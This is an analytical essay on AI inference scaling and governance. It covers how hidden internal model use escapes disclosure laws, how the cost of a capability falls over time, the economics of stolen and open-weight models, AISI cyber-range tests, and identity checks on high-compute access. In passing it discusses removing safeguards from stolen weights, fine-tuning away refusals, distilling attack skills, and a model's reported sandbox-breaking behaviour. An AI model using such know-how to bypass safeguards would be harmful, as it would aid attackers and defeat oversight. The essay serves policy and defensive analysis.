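Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for signs of a longer cycle. Developers increasingly train small models on more text than the standard formula for using a training budget recommends, and model size relative to that formula has roughly halved every 15 months. Inference has also become much cheaper. Both trends reduce the cost of generating long reasoning for training, so Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the cycle are in place,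 although the cycle itself isn't visible in the data. The trends are only weak evidence that anyone is running it, because companies also want small, cheap models to serve customers.

Outsiders don't know how many rounds any company has run, how much of each improvement survives distillation, or whether gains in mathematics carry over to other work. The cycle could also stall if distillation plateaus early, requires a larger model each time or needs years of engineering, as Ord suggests it might. If each round took weeks, a developer would have far fewer chances to improve its model than AlphaGo Zero had.

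### How far behind are outsiders?

OpenAI released its mathematical results much sooner than the model that produced them. The Unique Games manuscript is dated 23 September, and OpenAI released it 13 days later. OpenAI first announced a result from the model on 8 September but still hadn't released the model by 29 November, almost 12 weeks later.

Thirteen days may be unusually short, because a company gains prestige from announcing a famous proof. A developer that used private inference to find a cheaper way to train models would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Even in mathematics, secrecy affected other people's work. Three computer scientists rushed to publish their own result on Unique Games after hearing rumours of an AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems in the October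 release that he had worked on for years, according to e15.

Secrecy can also make outsiders overestimate a model. When OpenAI announced the ten results of August, it acknowledged that the model had failed on other major problems but didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek. OpenAI gave the number of attempts in October. Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too. In late November, OpenAI also disclosed internal measurements of its systems' capabilities for the first time, according to t3n's *Sorge vor Kontrollverlust* (2026). Companies can stop voluntary disclosures whenever they become inconvenient.

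If a better private model produces better research and training data, the benefits will go first to the few firms with enough chips to use it heavily. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a company programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Researchers who can use unreleased models still have an advantage over them.

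However, no single firm seems to have a secure lead. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about what computers can calculate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that both companies included proofs in Lean. Such competition could prevent either company from getting far ahead of the other, even as both increase their lead over everyone else.

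### What must companies disclose about internal use?

Laws that apply only when a company releases a model can miss months of heavy internal use. The European Union, California and New York deal with this differently.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What triggers the main duties | Placing a model on the EU market | Training compute and company revenue | Much the same as California |
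| Internal use | Unclear | Covered for catastrophic risks | Much the same as California |

Ord warns that the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful models require oversight only once a company places a model on the EU market. That may be slightly too strong, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's training-compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses of models, but adds that models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company could still argue that the duties don't apply to a model it never intends to sell.

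California is more explicit, requiring large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. The public doesn't have a right to see these summaries. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could increase its private inference a hundredfold and have nothing to report, as long as its assessments found no danger on that scale.

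New York modelled the final version of its law on California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, rather than the 15 days California generally allows.

None of the three laws requires a company to publish how much inference it uses privately or what its best unreleased model can do. Ord thinks it would be very valuable to make companies disclose their systems' current capabilities and their plans to improve them in the near term.

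### Regulating the company instead of the model

Entity-based regulation places duties on a company because of what kind of company it is, whatever stage its models have reached, so the duties can cover internal deployment from the first day. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, and Ord thinks the secrecy of private inference strengthens their argument.

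California's law is already partly entity-based, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But revenue is a poor guide to private capability. A company that kept all its models to itself would earn nothing from selling them, so it might escape those duties while spending billions on chips.

A threshold based on research spending would cover that company. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would have covered Anthropic in 2025 based on its spending on research compute alone. Such a threshold might also cover a carmaker developing self-driving software, unless the law defined AI research narrowly. It would miss a small group running a powerful open-weight model, but legislators could address that by keeping some rules for models alongside the rules for companies.

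Regulators could ask each covered company for a confidential quarterly report on its best internal model, the largest inference budget it has tested and the number of agents it runs. These reports could reveal a cycle like AlphaGo Zero's even if the products on sale stayed the same. They would be useful only if regulators could check them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so cloud companies could confirm how much capacity they supply, though not necessarily how it is used. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory mostly use their parent companies' chips, so regulators would need another way to check their reports.

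## How long does a paying user's advantage last?

Someone who can spend $50,000 on a task may get a result that a rival with $500 can't. That advantage ends when the same result costs $500. The fixed-capability cost is the lowest price at which some system reaches a stated level of performance. If it starts at *C* and falls *r*-fold each year, it is *C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. It reaches a smaller budget, *B*, after this many years:

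*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*)

| Annual fall in cost (*r*) | From $50,000 to $500 | From $5,000 to $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |

The length of the lead depends only on *r* and the ratio between the two budgets. If costs fall tenfold a year, a user who spends ten times as much as a rival leads by one year, and each additional year of lead requires another tenfold increase in spending.

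### How fast do costs fall?

The $50,000 figure is Epoch AI's hypothetical price for the first AI that could perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model. Epoch objects that Ord calculated his hourly costs only from models that were state of the art at release, so those costs don't show how cheaply later models can do the same work.

Epoch illustrates its rough estimate of a five- to tenfold annual fall in cost with results on the FrontierMath problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort matched that result with about 5 million. After accounting for token prices, Epoch estimates that the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

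*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar range with more data. It calculated each model's cost on three benchmarks by multiplying the tokens the model used by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
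| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software result is based on 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough that costs may have risen. This uncertainty matters because software repair is the closest of the three to paid work.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall in price to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. If hardware prices and profit margins stopped falling, *r* would be about 3, and a hundredfold fall would take four years instead of two or three.

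A newer Epoch study, *The plunging price of thought*, found a faster decline. Roodman (2026) and his colleague Luke Emberson estimated that the cost of a given score on five benchmarks had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

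In the study's best-known example, the price fell much faster than average. A version of OpenAI's o3 released in January 2025 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well in mid-2026 for $0.0004. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives this as a 725-fold fall in under 18 months. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

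Costs also fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the study found costs initially fell 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year), slowing to 32% a quarter (about 4.7-fold a year) after two years. If the decline slowed steadily between those rates, the price would fall from $50,000 to $500 in about 16 months, compared with 22 months at a constant 13-fold a year. The buyer of a new result therefore loses the advantage sooner than the average rate suggests, while an older capability takes longer to become very cheap.

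One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors reach it too. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese summary of the report, notes that the study didn't test this explanation. If the explanation is right, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits, and a chip shortage could delay the fall by weakening competition.

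These estimates probably understate how long many people wait. They assume that a user always switches to the cheapest model that can do the task, which few users do. Developers may also train models for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that small models distilled from larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so a cheap model may reach an expensive one's benchmark score long before it can do the same work as well.

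### Why token prices and task prices disagree

Token prices and task prices can move in opposite directions, because the number of tokens a task needs also changes. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token. An index of token prices would have risen sharply even though the result had become cheaper.

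Estimates can also overstate how fast prices fall. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the price of reaching various benchmark scores had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but it measured price in dollars per million tokens. Reasoning models often have low token prices but use many tokens. Gundlach and colleagues think this is one reason their own estimates are lower, and Epoch no longer considers the earlier study ideal evidence.

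The slowest estimate of the price decline comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which used benchmark scores to compare the list prices of equally capable models in different months, across the market for text and code models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take about nine years.

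Part of the difference arises because Zhu's main index covers the whole market, while a user with little money looks for the cheapest option. Yet even the lowest price per token among models in the top quarter of capability as of January 2025 fell by only 57% a year, or 2.3-fold. The rest of the difference probably reflects the time periods, the benchmarks and the falling number of tokens that models need for a given result.

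Nor can Zhu's data show what happened to the price of a completed task. The trend changes direction with the method and starting month:

| Months covered | Annual change in price per task |
|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | 120% rise |
| March to July 2026 | 38% fall |

All three confidence intervals include zero, and the paper's November 2026 revision withdrew an earlier per-task result. The main problem is that Zhu's source counted each model's tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's study, so they can't confirm or refute a 13-fold fall.

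Zhu's monthly figures show that prices fall in steps. Half the total decline in the main index came in February and September 2025, because cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data in those months. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall. A paying user's advantage may therefore last for months and then disappear on the day a competitor releases a cheap model, which a formula with a constant *r* can't predict.

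### From $3,000 to 52 cents

A paying user's advantage can disappear within two years, as it did on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a system has to work out a rule from a few examples. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run o3 at its high setting in December 2024. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a higher score, 98%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle.

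The price fell about 5,800-fold in at most 19 months. Assuming a tenfold fall each year, the formula would have given a wait of 3.8 years. But ARC-AGI-1 was a famous target, and developers had more than a year to improve their models on similar puzzles. Developers make no such effort on a law firm's or laboratory's hardest problem, so the price of solving it may fall much more slowly.

### Why the gap can stay open

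The user with $500 eventually gets the result that once cost $50,000, but by then $50,000 may buy something better. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more people can reach a given level of performance as its cost falls, and a performance effect, in which people who keep spending the same amount reach a higher level.

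Pilz and colleagues wrote about spending on training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021. The same reasoning applies to inference if spending more on it keeps improving results.

In the invented example below, costs fall tenfold a year. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points to a user's score, up to a maximum of 100.

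| Year | Score for $10 | Score for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |

In two years, the access effect cuts the price of a score of 60 from $1,000 to $10, and the performance effect raises the score that $1,000 buys from 60 to 100. A user who spends $1,000 therefore stays 40 points ahead of one who spends $10 until the first user reaches the maximum score, and the second catches up only after that. Without a maximum, the gap would last indefinitely, however cheap each score became.

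The gap can widen if the leaders also spend more each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-performing model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of any given score fell. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much.

As the best result gets more expensive each year, users with fixed budgets wait longer to afford it. Suppose the cost of the best result triples each year, while the cost of any given result falls tenfold each year. Such a user then waits almost six months longer for next year's best result than for this year's. If the cost of the best result rises 18-fold each year instead, the extra wait is 15 months.

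How much a small budget gains over time depends on the task. In Gundlach and colleagues' AIME data, a ten-cent model performed about as well as a one-dollar model had three months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, progress within a fixed budget had levelled off by late 2025, and roughly half the overall improvement was associated with higher spending. Luna later answered the same questions cheaply, so that plateau may have been temporary.

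Open-weight models also spread access, because hosting companies compete to offer them cheaply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 study by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, which found that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. That figure is general, and the gap may differ in a particular field such as cybersecurity. It also compares capability rather than cost, so a user who can't afford a large inference budget for the open model has to wait longer than four months.

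Gundlach and colleagues found that open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models mostly held the top scores. Tabarrok thinks open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because closed models are also rapidly getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance.

### Will the meek catch up?

In a 2025 paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that the gap will eventually narrow even if the leaders keep increasing their spending much faster than everyone else. "Meek" models are those that developers train on limited budgets. The argument starts from the way a language model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, falls as training compute grows. A simplified version is:

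loss = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *k* / *x*<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *x* is the amount of compute, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and *k* and *a* are positive constants. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Even a developer with unlimited money therefore can't lead a model trained with compute *x* by more than *k*/*x*<sup>*a*</sup>. As chips and algorithms improve, *x* grows for everyone and this maximum lead shrinks. If *a* were 0.15, for example, a hundredfold increase in *x* would halve the maximum lead.

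Pilz and colleagues accept that leaders' advantage shrinks once performance approaches a ceiling. For instance, software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a slightly better version. The two arguments differ on how much a small difference in measured performance is worth. The meek-models argument assumes that models with nearly equal losses are nearly equally useful. In Pilz and colleagues' account, leaders keep their advantage only if they can still get extra value from better performance.

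Small differences in error rate might matter on long tasks. If a task has 1,000 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps completes the task 37% of the time, while one that makes a mistake on 0.2% of steps completes it 14% of the time. If both models became 100 times more reliable, their success rates would be 99% and 98%, and the better model's advantage on this task would almost disappear. The better model would still have a large advantage on a task of 100,000 steps.

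The meek-models argument is therefore probably right about any fixed task, as long as cheap models keep improving. A leader can still stay ahead in direct contests, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, or if harder tasks worth paying for keep turning up. The argument is about training, so it doesn't rule out a lead gained by buying more attempts with the same model.

### What a few months can secure

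Some advantages outlast the price difference that produced them. In most countries, a patent goes to the first applicant and lasts 20 years from the filing date. If a company spends $50,000 on inference to find a new compound and files first, it still has 18 years of exclusive rights when the same search costs $500 two years later. Rivals can use the cheaper search to look for compounds the patent doesn't cover, so the patent may lose its value before it expires.

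In software security, the value of a lead depends on how quickly people install patches. If a defender can afford a powerful search four months before attackers can, and users install the patches within two months, the flaws will be fixed before attackers can find them. If installation takes six months, attackers have two months to exploit them. A lead is worth more to an attacker than to a defender, because a later patch can't recover stolen data. Every software update requires a new search, so staying ahead means paying the frontier price repeatedly.

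An AI developer can use a temporary lead to build its next model. Suppose it gets a model that doubles its research speed, and its rival gets a similar one four months later. In those four months, the developer does research that would previously have taken eight. The rival can then cover the same ground in four months, so the developer is still four months ahead, but that lead now represents twice as much progress. If the model speeds up research by only 10%, the developer gains 12 days of extra progress in four months.

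Pilz and colleagues mention other ways to make an early lead last. Leaders may attract the best researchers and keep their algorithmic improvements secret. They may also build AI into products that customers find hard to leave, which could preserve their market position even after rivals match their models.

By contrast, a firm that pays for better translations than its competitors loses its advantage as soon as they can afford the same quality, unless it has used the time to win loyal customers.

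### A warning before wide use

The time before a capability becomes cheap can also help people who never pay for it. Ord hoped that expensive early human-level systems would give policymakers and researchers time to prepare, and the same formula can be used to estimate roughly how much. If a testing organisation succeeds in designing a cyberattack for $10,000, a criminal with $100 might be able to do the same two years later if costs fall tenfold a year. At the faster initial rates in Roodman's study, the warning would be about 16 months.

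A tester who also stopped at $100 would get no warning, because the capability would appear in the test only when the criminal could already afford it. But testing at large budgets is expensive, especially if the tester has to repeat it for every important new model. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that upcoming capabilities are harder to evaluate and prepare for because heavy spending improves results while prices fall rapidly.

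Pilz and colleagues define a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. During this period, they want developers to share what they know with governments, and governments to strengthen defences. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, for example, companies that sell custom DNA could start checking orders before cheap models had the same ability. Developers could also use their stronger models to find and repair software flaws before weaker ones could exploit them. This works less well in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one had designed.

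A government or a large criminal group might be able to pay $10,000 per attempt from the start, so a high price gives no protection against either. A public demonstration can also shorten the warning period, because competitors learn from it what is possible and worth copying. Testers could avoid some of this by reporting dangerous results to governments privately, but the warning would then reach fewer of the hospitals, software firms and laboratories that need time to prepare.

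## Are stolen and open-weight models less useful when inference is expensive?

The warning period can end early if someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them. Whoever gets the weights avoids the whole cost of training, but how much that helps them depends on what the model costs to run.

Running a stolen model looked cheap when RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how AI companies could protect their weights. RAND cited estimates of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens for inference and $78 million for training GPT-4. At those prices, a 500-token answer costs at most a quarter of a cent, and a run of 100 million tokens at most $500. A thief could make 156,000 such runs before spending as much as it cost to train GPT-4.

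### Why free weights save a heavy user little

Ord considers a scenario in which training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-5, while inference per task grows 100-fold. Stealing the weights still saves only the cost of training a GPT-5-level model, and that saving shrinks about fourfold a year as training gets cheaper, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. The thief's inference bill is 100 times higher. Inference makes up most of the total cost for anyone who runs the model as heavily as companies run today's leading models, and free weights don't reduce the inference cost. The same applies to people who download open-weight models.

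The invented routes from the discussion of costs show the difference. Each use costs one cent on route A and $1 on route B. Suppose a user has 500 million tasks:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Running 500 million tasks | $5 million | $500 million |
| Share of the total that free weights save | 99.5% | 17% |

On route B, the thief still needs $500 million and enough chips to spend it on. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices.

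But the table compares theft with training a model from scratch, whereas most users would buy access at a price that includes the provider's profit. At Anthropic's gross margin of 85%, someone with free weights and equally cheap computing would pay 85% less than the list price. Even if their computing cost three times as much as Anthropic's, they would save 55%. Free weights can therefore be valuable to a heavy user even when inference is most of the cost, as long as providers' margins stay high.

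Waiting for prices to fall helps the holder of a stolen model less than the rapid fall in the cost of a given result suggests, because part of that fall comes from better models and a stolen copy doesn't improve. The price performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, according to Heim and Pilz in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. At that rate, better hardware alone would cut the $500 million bill only to $250 million in two years.

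### When one answer is enough

Ord makes an exception for someone who wants only a few answers, such as information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. A thief might use the route B model for one task and spend $10,000 on it, 10,000 times the usual amount. Getting the weights for free would then save $100 million of the $100.01 million total, or 99.99%.

For someone who wants only one answer, the realistic alternative to stealing a model is to buy the answer from a provider, since nobody would train a model for that. Buying would save the cost of a theft. If the provider refuses to sell the answer, the thief can use the stolen weights to get it.

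Heavy spending also lets more models produce a dangerous result. Suppose a strong model could complete a harmful task for $100 and a weaker one could do it for $10,000. Someone with a million such tasks would save $9.9 billion by using the strong model, so they would badly want its weights. For a single task the saving is only $9,900, and a weaker model that anyone can download might be good enough.

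Budgets on this scale are realistic. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so for $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, so an attack on a real company could cost much more.

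The number of tasks also affects when a user should stop spending. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that the cost per success first falls as the token budget grows, then rises as more tokens go to runs that still fail. A user with millions of tasks would stop where that cost is lowest, but someone who needs one particular answer may keep paying well beyond that point.

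### Criminals, firms and states

The budgets below are illustrative. Each run costs $200, slightly more than the cheaper of AISI's two results.

| Actor | Budget | Number of runs | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | $100,000 | 500 | Can rent a few |
| Large firm | $100 million | 500,000 | Long contracts or its own data centres |
| State | $1 billion | 5 million | Chips at home and abroad, though export controls restrict some states |

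Some states could spend this much. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million. One per cent of $400 million would pay for 20,000 runs.

A shortage of chips limits heavy users much more than light ones. By the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.6, a rack of 72 GB200 chips can run about 290 long-context streams. If each task occupied one stream for 15 hours, the rack could finish 100 tasks in 15 hours but would need almost six years to finish a million. A national centre with 10,000 of these chips could finish a million in about 16 days.

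A criminal group can therefore afford Ord's exception but not bulk use, and it may not need to steal a model if an open-weight one is good enough. A large firm has the money and chips for bulk use, but using stolen weights would risk a lawsuit. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and use it to recognise a stolen copy being sold publicly. In practice, most firms will be deciding whether to use open weights.

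Banerjee thinks a stolen model would be most valuable if its developer hadn't released it and it greatly accelerated AI research. In his example, a country that trails in AI steals a model that makes its AI research five times faster. But research takes a great many runs of the model as well as experiments, so Ord's argument about bulk use applies. A country short of chips might get only a small part of that acceleration.

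### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

The value of stealing a closed model also depends on how good the open-weight ones are. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It concluded that they trailed the frontier on cyber by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

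AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also tested them on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI generally averaged the results of ten runs.

| Model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
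|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with closed models four months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

The headline range slightly overstates how well DeepSeek compares with the best closed models, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't one of them for cyber tasks. AISI has fewer network tests than short tasks, so it considers the network result weaker evidence.

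AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. The results also don't show whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 close in general capability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. That gap is somewhat longer than Epoch's general estimate of four months.

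At list prices, the open models were much cheaper to run. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ord assumes that an open model needs far more inference than a closed one of equal capability. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, however, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. AISI didn't run the open models through their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed.

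### Can extra spending close the gap?

Open-weight models probably still trail the best closed models when both have the same inference budget. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average with 100 million tokens, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

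Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. If Kimi's runs were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, 12 runs would have a 72% chance of at least one success and would cost about $1,000 at $85 each. But the 10% figure is very uncertain because it is based on one success in ten runs, and a real target might notice the failed attempts.

Stronger models also tend to gain more from a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time:

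| Model | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| The current frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours |

With equal budgets, the current frontier is 3 to 3.5 times ahead of the weaker model. But with 50 million tokens, the weaker model can handle tasks twice as long as the frontier can with 2.5 million. If an open model behaved the same way, an attacker who spent heavily on one target could outperform a defender who had a better model but spread their budget over thousands of systems.

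Extra inference helps only up to a point. In UK AISI and CAISI's tests of 41 known browser flaws, the leading US models developed attacks that could run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. If such attacks are beyond it, more attempts won't help. Ruiloba Portilla found that performance levelled off at large token budgets in models from every period he examined. Of two open-weight OpenAI models he compared, the larger gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific coding benchmark, but the smaller gained more on another benchmark.

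A model that runs out of tokens wouldn't necessarily do better with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one unnamed model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in a hacking benchmark, yet a much larger budget barely improved its results.

Extra spending may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on offensive tasks rose steadily with spending. On defensive tasks, where models investigated security incidents, the strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls. DeepSeek V4 Flash made more than 100 and still scored lower. According to the paper, extra money in these investigations often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the key clue.

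### What else the weights provide

Someone who runs a model on their own chips avoids the provider's monitoring, filters and account bans. They can often train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of the two Chinese models.

Further training has legitimate uses too. A hospital could train an open model on its own records without sending them to another company, and no provider could withdraw the model later. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

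Distillation could weaken Ord's argument about bulk use, because it cuts the cost of every later answer. Suppose the thief on route B pays $1 each for a million careful answers, then uses them to train a smaller model that costs one cent per use. If the smaller model were just as good, 500 million tasks would cost about $6 million plus the cost of training it, instead of $500 million.

People can also distil a closed model through its public service, but only from the answers its safeguards allow. A US science adviser accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that this could explain why Kimi does worse on cyber tasks than on general benchmarks, since Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks. The accusation is unproven, and the explanation is speculative.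 Someone who stole Fable's weights could remove its safeguards and distil its cyberattack skills too.

### Does this change the case for protecting or releasing weights?

Expensive inference weakens the commercial case for securing weights, because a rival needs enormous computing capacity to profit from a stolen model at scale. It hardly weakens the security case, because states and many criminal groups would still pay for a dangerous result that cost hundreds or even thousands of dollars. Ord's claim that inference scaling "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights therefore seems right for bulk use but wrong for the few uses that worry governments most.

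Weight security matters most for models that can do dangerous things no open model can, including unreleased models. It can preserve that gap only until open models catch up. An attacker who spends heavily on inference against a single valuable target may close the gap sooner for that target, so defenders may have less than the full four to seven months.

High inference costs reduce the benefits of open release more than they reduce its worst risks. Someone who wants one harmful answer can still pay for it, even when a school that wants to answer millions of questions may be unable to afford them. This justifies caution only for models with dangerous capabilities, and open models remain a cheap option for most other work. Developers can't recall weights after publishing them, so they should test what a model can do with a very large inference budget before release. In AISI's work on inference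 scaling, about 8% of the cyber tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a developer that stopped testing at 10 million would have missed them.

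## Can identity checks on high-compute access prevent misuse?

A provider can ask its customers who they are and what they want its best models for, but nobody can vet a person who runs a downloaded model on their own chips. If the most dangerous results needed so much inference that only a few large companies could supply it, those companies could refuse to sell it to criminals.

Leicht expected inference scaling to help prevent misuse in this way, at least for a while. He argued that extortionists and similar groups would use a cheap tool but generally wouldn't spend heavily to build their own AI infrastructure, so they would have to buy from one of the few services with enough chips. Those services are fairly good at stopping users from tricking their models, governments can regulate them and hold them liable, and they have strong commercial reasons not to help criminals.

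### Checks by model, subject and spending

A provider can require an identity check for a particular model, for requests on a sensitive subject, or for use above a certain amount of compute. Anthropic and OpenAI already do the first two. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for cybersecurity, only to customers it has vetted, and OpenAI does the same with GPT-6 Cyber. On models that anyone can buy, both companies screen requests for dangerous cybersecurity work and relax the screening for approved users.

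Anthropic's restriction on access to Mythos 5.2 is in effect a restriction on certain subjects. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable's filters block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers those requests instead. Mythos has looser safeguards.

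Screening the public models is probably the more important of the two measures. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. If Anthropic restricted Mythos but left Opus unscreened, anyone could buy most of the same ability.

Price plays almost no part in how Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same token prices for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, and an earlier Anthropic guide, *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, describes the company's vetting programme as free. OpenAI requires even customers who have signed a contract to get approval. Individuals need a paid plan, but a user who spends $100 on Mythos goes through the same vetting as one who spends $1 million. The American export rule of November 2026 does depend on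 an amount of compute, but it applies to Chinese companies and counts chips rather than tokens.

Identity checks triggered by spending alone would work badly. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on a simulated company network cost $168, the same as three of the $56 agent runs priced earlier. A $168 limit would therefore trigger a check on every firm that ran three long coding jobs, while a criminal could attempt 59 such attacks before reaching a $10,000 limit. Spending is more useful as a second signal. For example, a provider could look more closely at an account that has spent $10,000 on requests its filters have already flagged as suspicious.

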